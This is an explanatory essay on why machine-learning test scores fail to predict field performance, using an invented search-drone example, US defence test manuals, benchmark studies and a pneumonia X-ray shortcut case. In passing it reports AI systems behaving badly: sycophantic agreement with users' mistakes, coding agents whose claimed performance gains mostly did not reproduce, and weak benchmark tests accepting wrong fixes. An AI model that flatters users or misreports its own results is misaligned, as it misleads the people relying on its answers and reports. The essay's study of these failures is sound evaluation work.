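# From test results to performance in use: choosing test conditions and predicting emergent behaviour in machine-learning systems

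## Why a good test result may not carry over to use

Developers build a machine-learning model by giving a program many examples and letting an algorithm adjust it until its answers match the right ones, rather than by writing out a procedure. Models recognise faces, transcribe speech, answer questions in ordinary language and, as agents, carry out tasks with other software. Before people rely on a model, someone tests it by running it on a limited set of cases and counting how often the output is right. After release, people use the model in real settings, called the field, under conditions that nobody has fully listed. Evaluation is the attempt to infer performance in the field from test results.

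A good test result often fails to predict how well a system will perform in use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, reached that conclusion about current evaluation techniques in general, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes an example from a real search for a missing person, Patricia Wu-Murad. Two researchers, Manzini and Murphy, ran two programs on 18,759 video frames from the search. One was a detector that had found 84% of the people in HERIDAL, a standard collection of aerial photographs from mountain-search exercises, and the other flags anything unusual. Neither program produced a useful lead. The detector missed members of the search team and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as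 people.

### The search drone

The search drone is an invented example, with made-up numbers, that makes the vocabulary easier to follow. A company builds a model that detects missing people in photographs taken by a drone. Its engineers fly the drone over open hillside on clear summer days and collect 10,000 photographs, each with one person in it. They use 8,000 for training. The model marks a spot in each photograph, and an algorithm compares the spot with the person's true position and slightly corrects the model's internal numbers. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The engineers keep the other 2,000 photographs out of training as the held-out test set. The model finds the person in 1,900 of them, and the company reports a score of 95%.

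Holding data out is sound practice, because a model can memorise its training examples, and a high score on those would prove little. Developers commonly set aside 10 to 30% of their data, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). But the 2,000 photographs show the same hills in the same summer and were taken with the same camera.

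A factor is a variable that may change the result. Factors for the search drone include light, weather and ground. A factor's levels are the values it takes in a test: day and night for light; clear, rain and fog for weather; open and forest for ground. A condition is one combination of levels, such as night, rain and forest. These three factors give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions, and the held-out test set covers one of them.

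The field distribution is how often each kind of input or condition occurs in real use. Suppose that 60% of searches take place by day and 40% at night, and that the model finds 95% of people by day and 45% at night. Leaving every other factor aside, it will find 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45% = 75% of people in the field. This is lower than the daytime score of 95% because the mix of cases has changed, even though the model is the same. Engineers use the term distribution shift for such a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in the field.

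Real shifts can be this large or larger. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a survey from 2025, describes what happens to detectors built for ordinary ground-level photographs when researchers apply them to images from drones: one well-known detector lost 50% of its performance and another 30%. (*Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) attributes the loss to altitude and to the cameras. Part of it may simply be that a person is harder to see from the air, for any detector.)

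It is hard to predict which changes in conditions will most reduce a system's performance. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, altered search-and-rescue photographs to imitate rain, smoke, dust, low light and other disaster conditions, then ran three detectors on them. On one of their two image collections, simulated rain made the detectors miss at most 11% of the people they had found in clear conditions. When the light was cut to roughly a twentieth, about the level of dim dusk, they missed all of those people. The low-light images were synthetic, but the result was nearly the same on 300 real night photographs, where the detectors found 2 of 759 people. An operator would have no warning, because the detector's output is the same whether it misses everyone or nobody is there.

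### What a held-out score supports

The engineers picked the search drone's 2,000 test photographs at random from the 10,000, so its 95% score is a good estimate of how the model would do on further photographs from the same source, with a margin of about one percentage point either way. That margin covers only chance variation in which photographs were picked, not the effect of night or forest. Collecting another 20,000 summer photographs would shrink the margin without making the score any more informative about a search in November.

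Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) write in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* that a held-out test measures how well a model generalises to unseen data from the same distribution, but does not guarantee how the model will behave after deployment. They also object to averaging test results, because it gives every case and every error the same weight. If a self-driving car misidentifies a pedestrian, the error counts no more than misidentifying a can in the road, and a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%.

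A claim about performance should therefore include the range of conditions tested. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a comparison with automated driving, where developers state the roads, weather and traffic for which they evaluated a vehicle, and anyone who wants to extend the conclusion to other conditions needs further evidence. Similarly, the claim "finds 95% of people" is incomplete without the conditions that the test covered, such as "on open hillside in clear summer daylight". The claim is also limited to what the testers measured. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, built prediction intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time for the quantity that a benchmark recorded, but 10% of the time for a related quantity that mattered in deployment and that the benchmark had not recorded.

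Test images from the same source as the training images can also be nearly identical to them. Venkat and Anjali examined HIT-UAV, a public collection of 2,898 thermal images from drones, and inferred from the file numbering that the images came from 39 separate recordings. All 39 had images in both the training set and the test set, so a detector could be trained on one frame and tested on another almost the same. On the published division of the data, their own small detector found 32.7% of people. When they kept whole recordings out of training, it found 12.3% and raised more false alarms. Venkat and Anjali label this comparison exploratory, partly because they had chosen one of the detector's settings using images that later served as test data. Even so, the size of the drop suggests that much of a published score can depend on overlap between training and test images that would not exist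 in a real search.

An AI agent's good results on practice cases may also fail to carry over to new ones. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 26 long engineering tasks, with some cases to practise on and others that the agents never saw. On the 21 tasks where both could be scored, the finished work scored 18 points lower on the hidden cases. The gap averaged 10.6 points where the practice cases resembled the hidden ones and 23.8 where the two differed by design. Without two tasks that required the work to carry over to new machines or new regions of the Earth, the second figure falls to 9.0. So a deliberate difference between practice and hidden cases did not always widen the gap, but it widened it greatly on those two tasks. The agents did not predict this, forecasting hidden scores of 75 to 82 on the two tasks and achieving 24 to 33.

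### Why learned behaviour differs from written code

A programmer who wants a thermostat to switch off at 21 degrees writes a line of code that does so. A tester can read the line, try 20.9 and 21.1, and be fairly confident about 15 and 30. Large programs are much harder to test, but a person has still written down what they should do. The Department of Defense regards AI of this older, hand-written kind as ordinary software, for which standard software testing is enough.

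Nobody writes such a line for the search drone. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions, notes that systems of this kind derive their logic from patterns in the training data. The engineers wanted a model that finds people, but training produced one that finds whatever distinguished people from hillside in the 8,000 photographs. That might be the human outline, or it might be a shortcut, such as the bright jackets the volunteers wore.

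The guidebook lists five difficulties that make it hard to generalise from tests of learned models:

- Outputs are unpredictable in practice. Usually the only way to learn what the search drone will mark in a new photograph is to run it on that photograph.
- Small changes in the input can produce sharply different outputs. A little dirt on the lens may be enough. Testers then have trouble even repeating a test, because they can recreate the weather and the hillside but not the exact image.
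- Many models are complex and opaque. The engineers can print out every number inside the search drone's model and still find no rule there to check.
- Models have very many parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. A vision model may have hundreds of millions and a language model billions, mostly with no straightforward meaning in terms of the task.
- Behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. Two training runs on identical data can even yield different models.

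Dependence on training data is probably the main reason test results fail to predict performance in the field, because it can introduce the same flaw into both the model and the test. If the training photographs misrepresent real searches, the model will perform poorly in real searches. If the test photographs came from the same flights, they will share the flaw, and the model will still do well on the test. The manual recommends an additional, independent test set that developers never see and that includes conditions absent from the training data.

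### Smooth envelopes and scattered failures

Engineers have long had to predict performance from a limited number of trials, and they do it well with aircraft. An aircraft has an operating envelope, a stated range of altitudes, speeds and weather conditions for its use. Inside the envelope, its behaviour mostly changes smoothly and slowly, so a test crew that has measured fuel consumption at 6,000 and 8,000 metres can estimate it at 7,000 without flying there. There are exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound, but engineers know from physics where to expect them.

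The Department of Defense warns that learned models may fail intermittently throughout the envelope rather than at its edge, and that in most cases no theory predicts where. The search drone might find a hiker from 60 metres and from 80 metres but miss her from 70, because from there a shadow falls across her legs. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, one detector found 39% of people through simulated smoke but only 6% through simulated dust, although both reduced image contrast by almost exactly the same amount. A tester who took contrast as the relevant quantity would have expected similar results.

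The difference from aircraft is one of degree. Averaged over thousands of photographs, the share of people found may well decline steadily as the light fades, and a tester can then interpolate between the light levels tested. But she cannot interpolate the result for one photograph, or assume that the worst result between two tested points is close to the results at those points. For this reason the Department of Defense wants testers to characterise average and worst-case performance separately, with different methods. It doubts that standard designed experiments, which rely on smoothness between test points, can find the worst cases.

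The US Air Force traditionally checked that an aircraft design met its technical specification, then that crews could use it on missions, before clearing it for service. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) concludes that this process fails for AI. A deployed model will meet conditions that its training data did not represent, and developers will keep retraining it as those conditions change, so there is no final version to test and approve.

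### Four meanings of emergent behaviour

After release, a system may score lower than it did in testing, or it may behave in ways that no test had shown. Engineers often call the second problem emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that nobody programmed and that tests of earlier versions, single parts or small samples did not reveal. The term covers four different things, which need different tests.

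A new version of a model may do something that earlier versions did not. The guidebook's example is ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs from a description, which somewhat surprised its developers. A new version can also lose an ability that the old one had. If the company retrains the search drone on winter photographs, the new version may stop finding people who are lying down. Testers can look for such changes by running both versions on the same cases.

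Behaviour can also arise from interactions between parts, people or agents that each work properly alone. On a voice link with a delay, people tend to start speaking and fall silent at the same time, a pattern that inspecting the link or either speaker alone would not reveal. Rostamzadeh and colleagues warn that when engineers combine several models, the errors may compound in ways that tests of the separate models cannot detect. Similarly, only a test of the search drone and its operator together could show that an operator who has dismissed forty false alarms in an hour may also dismiss a correct alert for the missing hiker.

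Other behaviour was present from the start but was too rare to appear in the test. If the model fails to detect anyone beside a certain kind of signpost, and one photograph in 50,000 shows someone there, a test on 2,000 photographs will most likely miss the fault. When somebody notices it later, this is because the model has processed enough photographs, not because it has changed.

Finally, a system's behaviour can change during use. Some systems keep learning from what they encounter. Others stay fixed while something around them changes, as when the first snow covers the hillside or an engineer updates the surrounding software. The Department of Defense calls the resulting gap between tested and fielded performance "drift". A test before release can at best suggest what to monitor.

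DoD Manual 5000.101 defines emergent behaviour as unexpected "patterns, actions, or behaviors" that were not explicitly programmed and that result when the simple components of a complex AI system interact. This covers behaviour that arises from interaction between parts, but it covers interaction with people and neighbouring systems only if "the system" is taken to include them. The definition doesn't mention change during use, although elsewhere in the manual the Department of Defense uses the term in that sense when it instructs testers to characterise emergent behaviour as a system learns from its inputs. The definition doesn't cover rare behaviour, which need not involve any interaction of components. It also excludes behaviour new to a version, unless a model's millions of parameters count as simple components, and the manual in any case exempts generative AI, which includes ChatGPT.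 A test plan that promises to "check for emergent behaviour" in the manual's sense could therefore leave out two of the four problems, rare behaviour and behaviour new to a version.

### The order of work

Testers who want to forecast field performance, not just get a score, first write down the claim they are testing: what the search drone should do, for whom, and in which conditions. They list the factors that could make the claim false and choose levels for each. Testing every combination is rarely practical, so they design the test by choosing which conditions to try. From the results they estimate performance in the field, giving each condition the weight it has in real searches. They also search deliberately for failures, because an average can be good despite serious ones. When a new version arrives, they forecast how its behaviour will differ from the old one's before anyone depends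 on it. Then they release it in stages, perhaps to one rescue team before twenty, and compare its performance with the forecast. If the first team's drone misses people in wet bracken, a factor was missing from the list, and the testers revise the list before the second team gets a drone.

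## Stating the claim and listing the conditions that matter

A test can settle a claim only if the claim names the system, the range of operating conditions, the outcome that counts as success and the quantity the testers will report. "The search drone finds missing people" is too vague for a test to disprove. A testable version would be "The model, running on the drone's own computer, marks at least 70% of the people it photographs on open hillside in dry weather, averaged over the day and night searches that rescue teams fly."

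### The four parts of a claim

The system may be the model alone, the whole product, or the product and the person who uses it. In Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense allows testers to examine a model as a standalone component, but also requires them to evaluate it with the system's other components and its human operators. Results can differ between these levels even when nobody retrains the model. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small computer, for example by storing its numbers less precisely, and the department asks testers to consider how this affects performance. If the drone company measured its 95% on a large office computer, the figure may not hold for a compressed version on the drone.

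The operating envelope of the search drone is a range of light, weather, ground and flying height. For a language model, the envelope must also include the tasks, because people can ask it for almost anything. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and, when asked about things that do not exist, invented answers up to 94% of the time. The levels are out of date because they describe models from early 2025 or before, but the width of the range is still a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure for "the model". A claim can also cover what happens outside the envelope, such as whether the operator can tell that the drone has flown into conditions it was never meant for.

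The outcome needs a rule that two people would apply in the same way. For the search drone, success might mean marking a location within two metres of the person. Such a rule is harder to write for a system that answers questions. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O’Brien (2025), a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, proposes one for military systems built on large language models (LLMs). Under her rule, an answer succeeds if it is correct, if a jury finds it satisfactory, or if it is an appropriate non-answer such as "I don't know".

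The last part of the claim is the quantity to report. An average over field conditions suits someone deciding whether a system is worth buying for many uses. A team leader about to launch a drone at midnight needs the figure for the worst condition she may face. Where each failure causes delay or harm, the number of failures per use or per hour is more informative than a percentage.

### One set of results, several verdicts

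The search drone example, with its invented numbers, shows how much the choice matters. As before, the model finds 95% of people by day and 45% at night, and 40% of searches are at night. Suppose also the drone takes 4,000 photographs an hour, nearly all of empty ground, and in 1% of them the model marks a spot where there is no person. When the model marks a real person, the operator acts on the mark nine times out of ten.

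| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model finds at least 90% of people by day | 95% | Pass |
| The model finds at least 70% of people, averaged over real searches | 75% | Pass |
| The model finds at least 70% of people both by day and at night | 45% at night | Fail |
| The model raises no more than 10 false alarms an hour | 40 an hour | Fail |
| The drone and its operator together find at least 70% of people | 75% × 90% = 67.5% | Fail |

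Even a model that is right about 99% of empty photographs interrupts the operator with a false alarm every minute and a half. The company's held-out test could not have measured the false-alarm rate, because each of its 2,000 photographs had a person in it.

The verdict can also depend on whether the test counts photographs or people. If the drone photographed each person three times and misses were independent, the model would find 1 − 0.55³ = 83% of people at least once at night. But the three photographs show the same person under the same bush, so misses will tend to occur together. The true figure is somewhere between 45% and 83%, and a test that scores single photographs cannot determine where.

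Testers should decide on the claim and its threshold before they see any results. Otherwise the company can run one test, look at the five rows above and publish one of the two that passed.

### When a convenient measure departs from the outcome

A rescue service wants missing people to come home alive. Such outcomes happen too rarely and take too long to serve as a test score, so testers count marks on photographs instead. A quantity that stands in for the one people care about is called a proxy. Nearly every test uses one, and a claim can be true of the proxy but false of the outcome.

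Suppose a software company gives its programmers an AI tool, and they then write twice as much code but release only 10% more software. A manager who measured output by the amount of code would believe that her team's output had doubled. But writing code is only one step towards a release. People must also decide what to build, review the code and make it work with everything else, so writing code faster may just leave more of it waiting for review and integration.

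Automatic grading introduces a different error when weak tests accept wrong answers, which can distort both the scores and the ranking of systems. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a fix for each, and automated tests check whether it works. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined whether those tests were strict enough. They added tests for parts of the code that the original tests never exercised. They also generated plausible but wrong fixes and strengthened the tests that accepted them. About one in five of the top 30 agents' previously accepted fixes then failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

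The grader can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers usually write a project's tests to check one particular change. Such tests may reject a different solution that is just as good. A benchmark score can therefore include errors in both directions, and these need not cancel out.

Whether people accepted the work is also a proxy, though a helpful one, since a project's maintainers may refuse code that passes every test because it breaks something else or because nobody could maintain it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 fixes that coding agents had proposed for performance problems, such as slow code. Projects accepted 57% of the fixes and rejected the rest. In 306 cases, the person who accepted the fix had also set the agent to work. Of those acceptances, 209 came within an hour, and 97% of the 209 carried no text written by a person. Acceptance also varied by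 project. Among software libraries, 59% accepted every fix they received and 24% accepted none, although some of that split may come from libraries that received only one or two fixes. When the researchers re-ran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear, which suggests that agents' own reports of success are a poor measure as well.

A more direct approach is to give the system real work and judge the results as one would judge an employee's. Staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with their own regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best two models scored 65% on average against the group's marking scheme. They give several reasons why benchmarks make models look more capable than this: they favour tasks that are easy to grade,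 developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks, and the scores usually compare a model with earlier models rather than with people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise the following month with six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

The two Epoch results also show why the choice of quantity matters. The same work may earn about two-thirds of the marks and still fall short of an employee's standard. Which measure matters depends on whether a person will finish what the model started. The tasks are also one organisation's, so the 65% shouldn't be assumed to hold in an accountant's office.

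Expert judgement is expensive, so many testers use a second language model to grade answers. O'Brien considers this suitable for simple questions with one right answer, but prefers a jury of experts for summaries and anything else that calls for judgement. She objects that the grading model also makes mistakes, so the score depends on both systems. Suppose a grader accepts 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A system that is right 70% of the time would score 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 30% = 77.6%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 84.4%. Both scores are too high, and the real difference of 10 points has shrunk to 6.8.

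Testers can keep an easy-to-measure proxy if they also measure the outcome, or something much closer to it, on a small sample. For the search drone, they could hide volunteers on a hillside for a dozen full exercises and record whether rescuers reached them and how long it took. If flights with more correct marks don't lead to faster rescues, the number of correct marks is a poor proxy.

### Where candidate factors come from

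Once the claim is written, testers list what could make it false. A list written from memory tends to contain little beyond obvious factors like light and weather. Several other sources are better for finding the factors people forget.

Testers can start by going through the task, because something can vary at every step. A search with the drone involves flying to an area, photographing it, marking the photographs, sending them to the operator, and walking to the spot. Flying speed affects blur, for instance, and a ridge between the drone and the operator may weaken the radio link, so that the operator sees a coarse image. O’Brien recommends that testers get a diagram of the system's architecture, because each component and each connection between components may suggest a factor. She would also break the user's work into mental steps, such as recalling a fact or weighing two documents against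 each other, and rank them by difficulty.

Operators know about conditions that no diagram shows. For example, a mountain rescuer could tell the engineers that lost people shelter against walls and under trees, or that crews fly lower in strong wind. Testers can also watch people use the system without a script and note the conditions for each result. O'Brien treats such observation as a necessary complement to designed experiments, partly because the notes help testers trace the cause of a surprise afterwards.

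Hazard analysis starts from a harm and works backwards to its possible causes. Here, the harm is that the drone passed over a living person and nobody came to rescue her. The model may have missed her, or the operator may have dismissed the model's mark. Both may also have been right, but the map position was wrong because the drone had poor satellite reception beneath a cliff. A list of only the conditions that change a photograph would omit satellite reception. The Department of Defense requires a risk assessment of this general kind to inform the test strategy.

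Records of the training data show what the model had no opportunity to learn. The search drone's photographs come from one season, one area and one camera, and the volunteers wore bright jackets. Any condition that stayed constant in the training data is a candidate factor. For this purpose, the department requires a data card, which explains where the data came from and how people collected and labelled them. Programme managers must also give testers access to the training data. Even complete records will not reveal every pattern that a model has learned, so testers need other methods to find the factors that nobody listed.

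Past incidents reveal factors that have already caused trouble. In the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a detector marked bushes, rocks and branches as people, so the kind of vegetation and the amount of loose rock belong on the list for any similar system. The department requires test teams to record the issues they discover so that later plans can use them. However, incident records are biased because they include only the failures that somebody noticed. If a drone flies over a hiker and the model misses her, the failure is recorded only if someone later finds her and compares her location with the flight path.

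### Factors for systems built on language models

For a camera, physics suggests most of the conditions to list, such as fog and darkness. The equivalents are less obvious when the input is a question in ordinary language. O'Brien lists them for retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which software looks up relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model writes an answer from them. She groups the factors under the user and the user's prompt (the typed request), the task, the documents, the system and the answer. The table gives a slightly simplified selection.

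| Group | Factor | Sample levels |
|---|---|---|
| User | Expertise in the subject | Novice, mid-career, advanced |
| User | Time available | Less than typical, typical, more than typical |
| Prompt | Typing error | None, in a minor word, in a key term |
| Prompt | Jargon | Niche definition, synonym, acronym |
| Prompt | Error in reasoning | False assumption, mistaken fact |
| Task | Mental difficulty | From listing or defining to summarising |
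| Documents | Machine readability | Digital from the outset, good scan, poor scan |
| Documents | Topic covered in the collection | Yes, no |
| System | Version or configuration | Before an update, after it |
| Answer | Sources needed | One page, several pages, several documents, documents that disagree |
| Answer | Negative answer | "No", a correction of the user, an answer that handles "except" or "but not" |

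Several of these factors come from known weaknesses of language models. Developers train the models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model may accept a user's mistake and build on it, a tendency called sycophancy. To test for it, O'Brien suggests including enough questions whose correct answer is "no", questions that rest on a false assumption, questions that contain a negation, and questions that the documents cannot answer. Another check is to reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer and see whether the system abandons it.

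She also recommends asking for the same fact in both directions. A model that learned "A is B" may fail when asked what B is, an effect researchers reported in 2023 as the "reversal curse". Models have changed greatly since then, and the direction of the question may no longer matter for a current one, but a few dozen pairs of questions would show whether it does.

A test plan should keep factors and results apart, because an analysis that treats a result as a factor may end up using success to explain success. O'Brien's answer group mixes the two. The number of documents that an answer draws on is a factor, because the tester sets it by choosing the question. Whether the answer is successful, or stays the same when the question is repeated, is a result. Her user group also mixes them, by listing the rate of task success with and without the language model. There, the factor is whether the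 person has the model, and the result is the success rate.

### Ranking the factors

O'Brien warns that even the simplest system of this kind has more factors than anyone can test. Testers therefore rank the factors by how much they are likely to affect the result, how often they occur in the field and how serious a failure would be.

Multiplying the first two gives a condition's effect on overall performance. The search drone's detection rate is 50 points lower at night than by day, and 40% of searches are at night, so darkness lowers overall performance by 0.4 × 50 = 20 points. Suppose the engineers guess that fog would lower the rate by 60 points and is present in 5% of searches. They also guess that the rate is 10 points lower for people who are lying down, as 30% of missing people are. Each of these conditions then lowers overall performance by 3 points. Posture should rank above fog,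 however, because the consequences of failure are worse. Someone lying still on a hillside is more likely to be injured and less likely to survive until a second flight.

These guesses may be wrong, as guesses about learned models often are. Vinaykumar and Kamasani, for example, found very different results for smoke and dust. A small pilot test is a better guide. The engineers could take fifty photographs at the most extreme level of each doubtful factor, then move any factor that causes a large drop in performance up the list. The pilot may still miss an interaction, such as fog that does little harm by day but reflects the drone's lamp at night.

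Multiplication also puts rare disasters at the bottom of the list, because a fault that affects one search in 5,000 barely changes the average even if it is fatal every time. Such factors need separate testing to find failures and should not be dropped because they rank low.

### Controlling, recording and randomising

Testers control a factor when they choose its level for each trial. This is the right way to handle a highly ranked factor that they can set, because it gives them enough trials at each level to compare. For example, they can schedule flights both by day and at night, and ask volunteers to lie down. Testers can also control a factor by holding it constant. O'Brien advises keeping the system fixed during a test, since small changes may noticeably affect performance, and repeating the test after each update. She also advises checking that earlier questions don't influence later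 answers, which is easiest to ensure by starting a new conversation for each question.

Some factors, such as wind speed or an operator's years of experience, are beyond the testers' control but easy to measure, so testers record them alongside each result. Recorded factors can show patterns worth investigating, but they provide weaker evidence of cause than controlled ones. If the model does worse on windy days, the cause could be the wind or the clouds that came with it.

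Testers randomise the things they can assign but don't want to study. Suppose the crew makes all its day flights in the first week and all its night flights in the second, and dust slowly collects on the lens. The night results would then include the effect of the dust, and the testers could not use the data to separate it from the effect of darkness. If the crew draws the order of flights by lot, dust will affect day and night about equally. It will still lower the scores, but testers will no longer mistake its effect for that of darkness.

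A second invented example shows a finished table. A mountain-rescue service has an assistant that answers volunteers' questions using the service's procedures, equipment manuals and radio instructions. The claim is that an experienced instructor would accept at least 90% of its answers in every condition tested.

| Factor | Levels | Why it may matter | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the documents | Yes, no | The assistant may invent a procedure | Control |
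| Old versions in the collection | No, yes | It may quote a withdrawn rule | Control |
| Assumption in the question | True, false | It may agree with a volunteer's mistake | Control |
| Format of the source page | Text, table, scan | The wind limits for flying are in a table | Control |
| Wording | Full sentence, radio shorthand | Volunteers in a hurry abbreviate | Control, with the same question in both forms |
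| Volunteer's experience | Years of service | New volunteers may ask vaguer questions | Record |
| Situation | Drill, real call-out | Stress changes how people ask | Record |
| Order of the questions | Any | Graders tire and become lenient or harsh | Randomise |
| Software version | One | An update may change any result | Hold constant, repeat after updates |

The testers deliberately vary five factors, which would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations if every factor applied to every question. Half of these combinations involve questions that the documents cannot answer, which have no source page. The three page formats don't apply to those questions, so their 24 combinations reduce to 8, leaving 24 + 8 = 32 in total. With ten questions for each combination, instructors would have to grade 320 answers, and one more factor with three levels would triple that.

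### What the Department of Defense requires of a test plan

Manual 5000.101 turns much of this into obligations for military programmes. Under it, a test plan must:

- identify and prioritise test cases for circumstances that may push the system outside its expected limits;
- describe how the training data relate to the test data, including how well they cover the expected conditions;
- explain when and how often developers retrain the models, and which tests they will then repeat;
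- separate real data from synthetic data;
- record any simulation that the testers use.

The broader test strategy must also include a plan for monitoring changes that would call for new tests, and a model card, a short document describing the model's intended uses, measured performance and limits. The department also asks for measures of whether the test data are adequate, a matter that belongs with the choice of combinations.

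The department's rules require four data sets, which is stricter than the usual division into training and test sets. Developers train the model on the first set and tune its settings on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both sides measure the same thing. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves, because developers who can see a test will improve the model on that test, even without meaning to. This set must share no examples with the others, represent real operations and allow for faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. For the search drone, it could be a collection of photographs from rescue teams' own winter flights that the company never sees.

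The manual has a large gap, however. It focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which people supply the right answer for each training example, as they did for the search drone. It expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover the rescue service's assistant or a drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. The manual is not entirely consistent about this, because it includes hallucinations, a typical fault of generative models, among the problems that a test plan must address.

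The exclusion still stands. The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War, and its official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, which has entries from as late as February 2026, gives the December 2024 version with no change recorded. Meanwhile, the department has been adopting generative models quickly. Its AI strategy of January 2026 called for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by law (Department of War, 2026). Parts of the manual may therefore be open to waiver even for the systems it covers. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department's policy has not kept up with models that do many tasks and change constantly, and that rushing an evaluation defeats its purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has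 established how it fails.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that large staff cuts in 2025 left the office that issued the manual with less oversight capacity and without the expertise to oversee some programmes.

A 30-day deadline leaves little time to work out from scratch which conditions matter, so it helps to have the factor table, the questions and the grading rules ready beforehand. O'Brien concedes that such a test takes a large investment at the start, but testers can then reuse it for each new version of the system. The rescue service could put its 320 questions to a new model within a day, and its instructors could spend the rest of the month grading the answers.

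## Finding incidental patterns that a model relies on

A factor table lists only the factors someone thought to include, and a model may depend on something else. Training reinforces anything that helps the model place its mark correctly. In the search drone's training photographs, the bright clothing was mostly orange vests. Orange is rare on a hillside and easy to pick out even when a person is only a few pixels tall, while the human outline changes with posture and angle.

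If 90% of the people in the photographs wear orange, a model that marked the largest orange patch would be right about nine times in ten, and only the remaining tenth would require it to learn anything about people. It would do just as well on the held-out test set and then miss nearly every hiker in a grey coat. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that if two features reduce the training error equally, nothing in the training process favours the one that the developers intended. They trained a model to tell land birds from water birds using pictures in which the background always matched the bird. On the worst combination of bird and background, it was right 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

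### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-documented early case from medicine. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The researchers trained a model on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai patients, holding out a fifth of those patients for testing, and used no Indiana X-rays in training. X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled as pneumonia far more often (34.2%) than those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

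The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The model reached 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two training hospitals but 0.815 on Indiana's.

The combined score of 0.931 was misleading. The same model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score could be higher than both because it also included comparisons between patients from different hospitals, where knowing the hospital helps a great deal. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined X-rays.

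A second model, trained to recognise the hospital from the image, correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping the corners would not have solved the problem, because the model could identify the source of an NIH image with at least 95% certainty from most individual regions of it.

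To test whether the pneumonia model relied on this, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every set, and the sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
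| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital didn't help predict whether a patient had the disease, the model scored almost the same on the internal test as in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive of disease, the model's internal score rose, but its Indiana score did not improve. The Indiana scores are uncertain by 0.07 to 0.1 either way because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the apparent decline in Indiana is less certain than the rise in the internal scores.

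Pooling the hospitals made the forecast for Indiana worse, because anyone relying on the score of 0.931 would have expected far too much. The original model's performance there did not suffer from the pooling, as models trained at a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756.

Using images from only one hospital may not avoid the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a model separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

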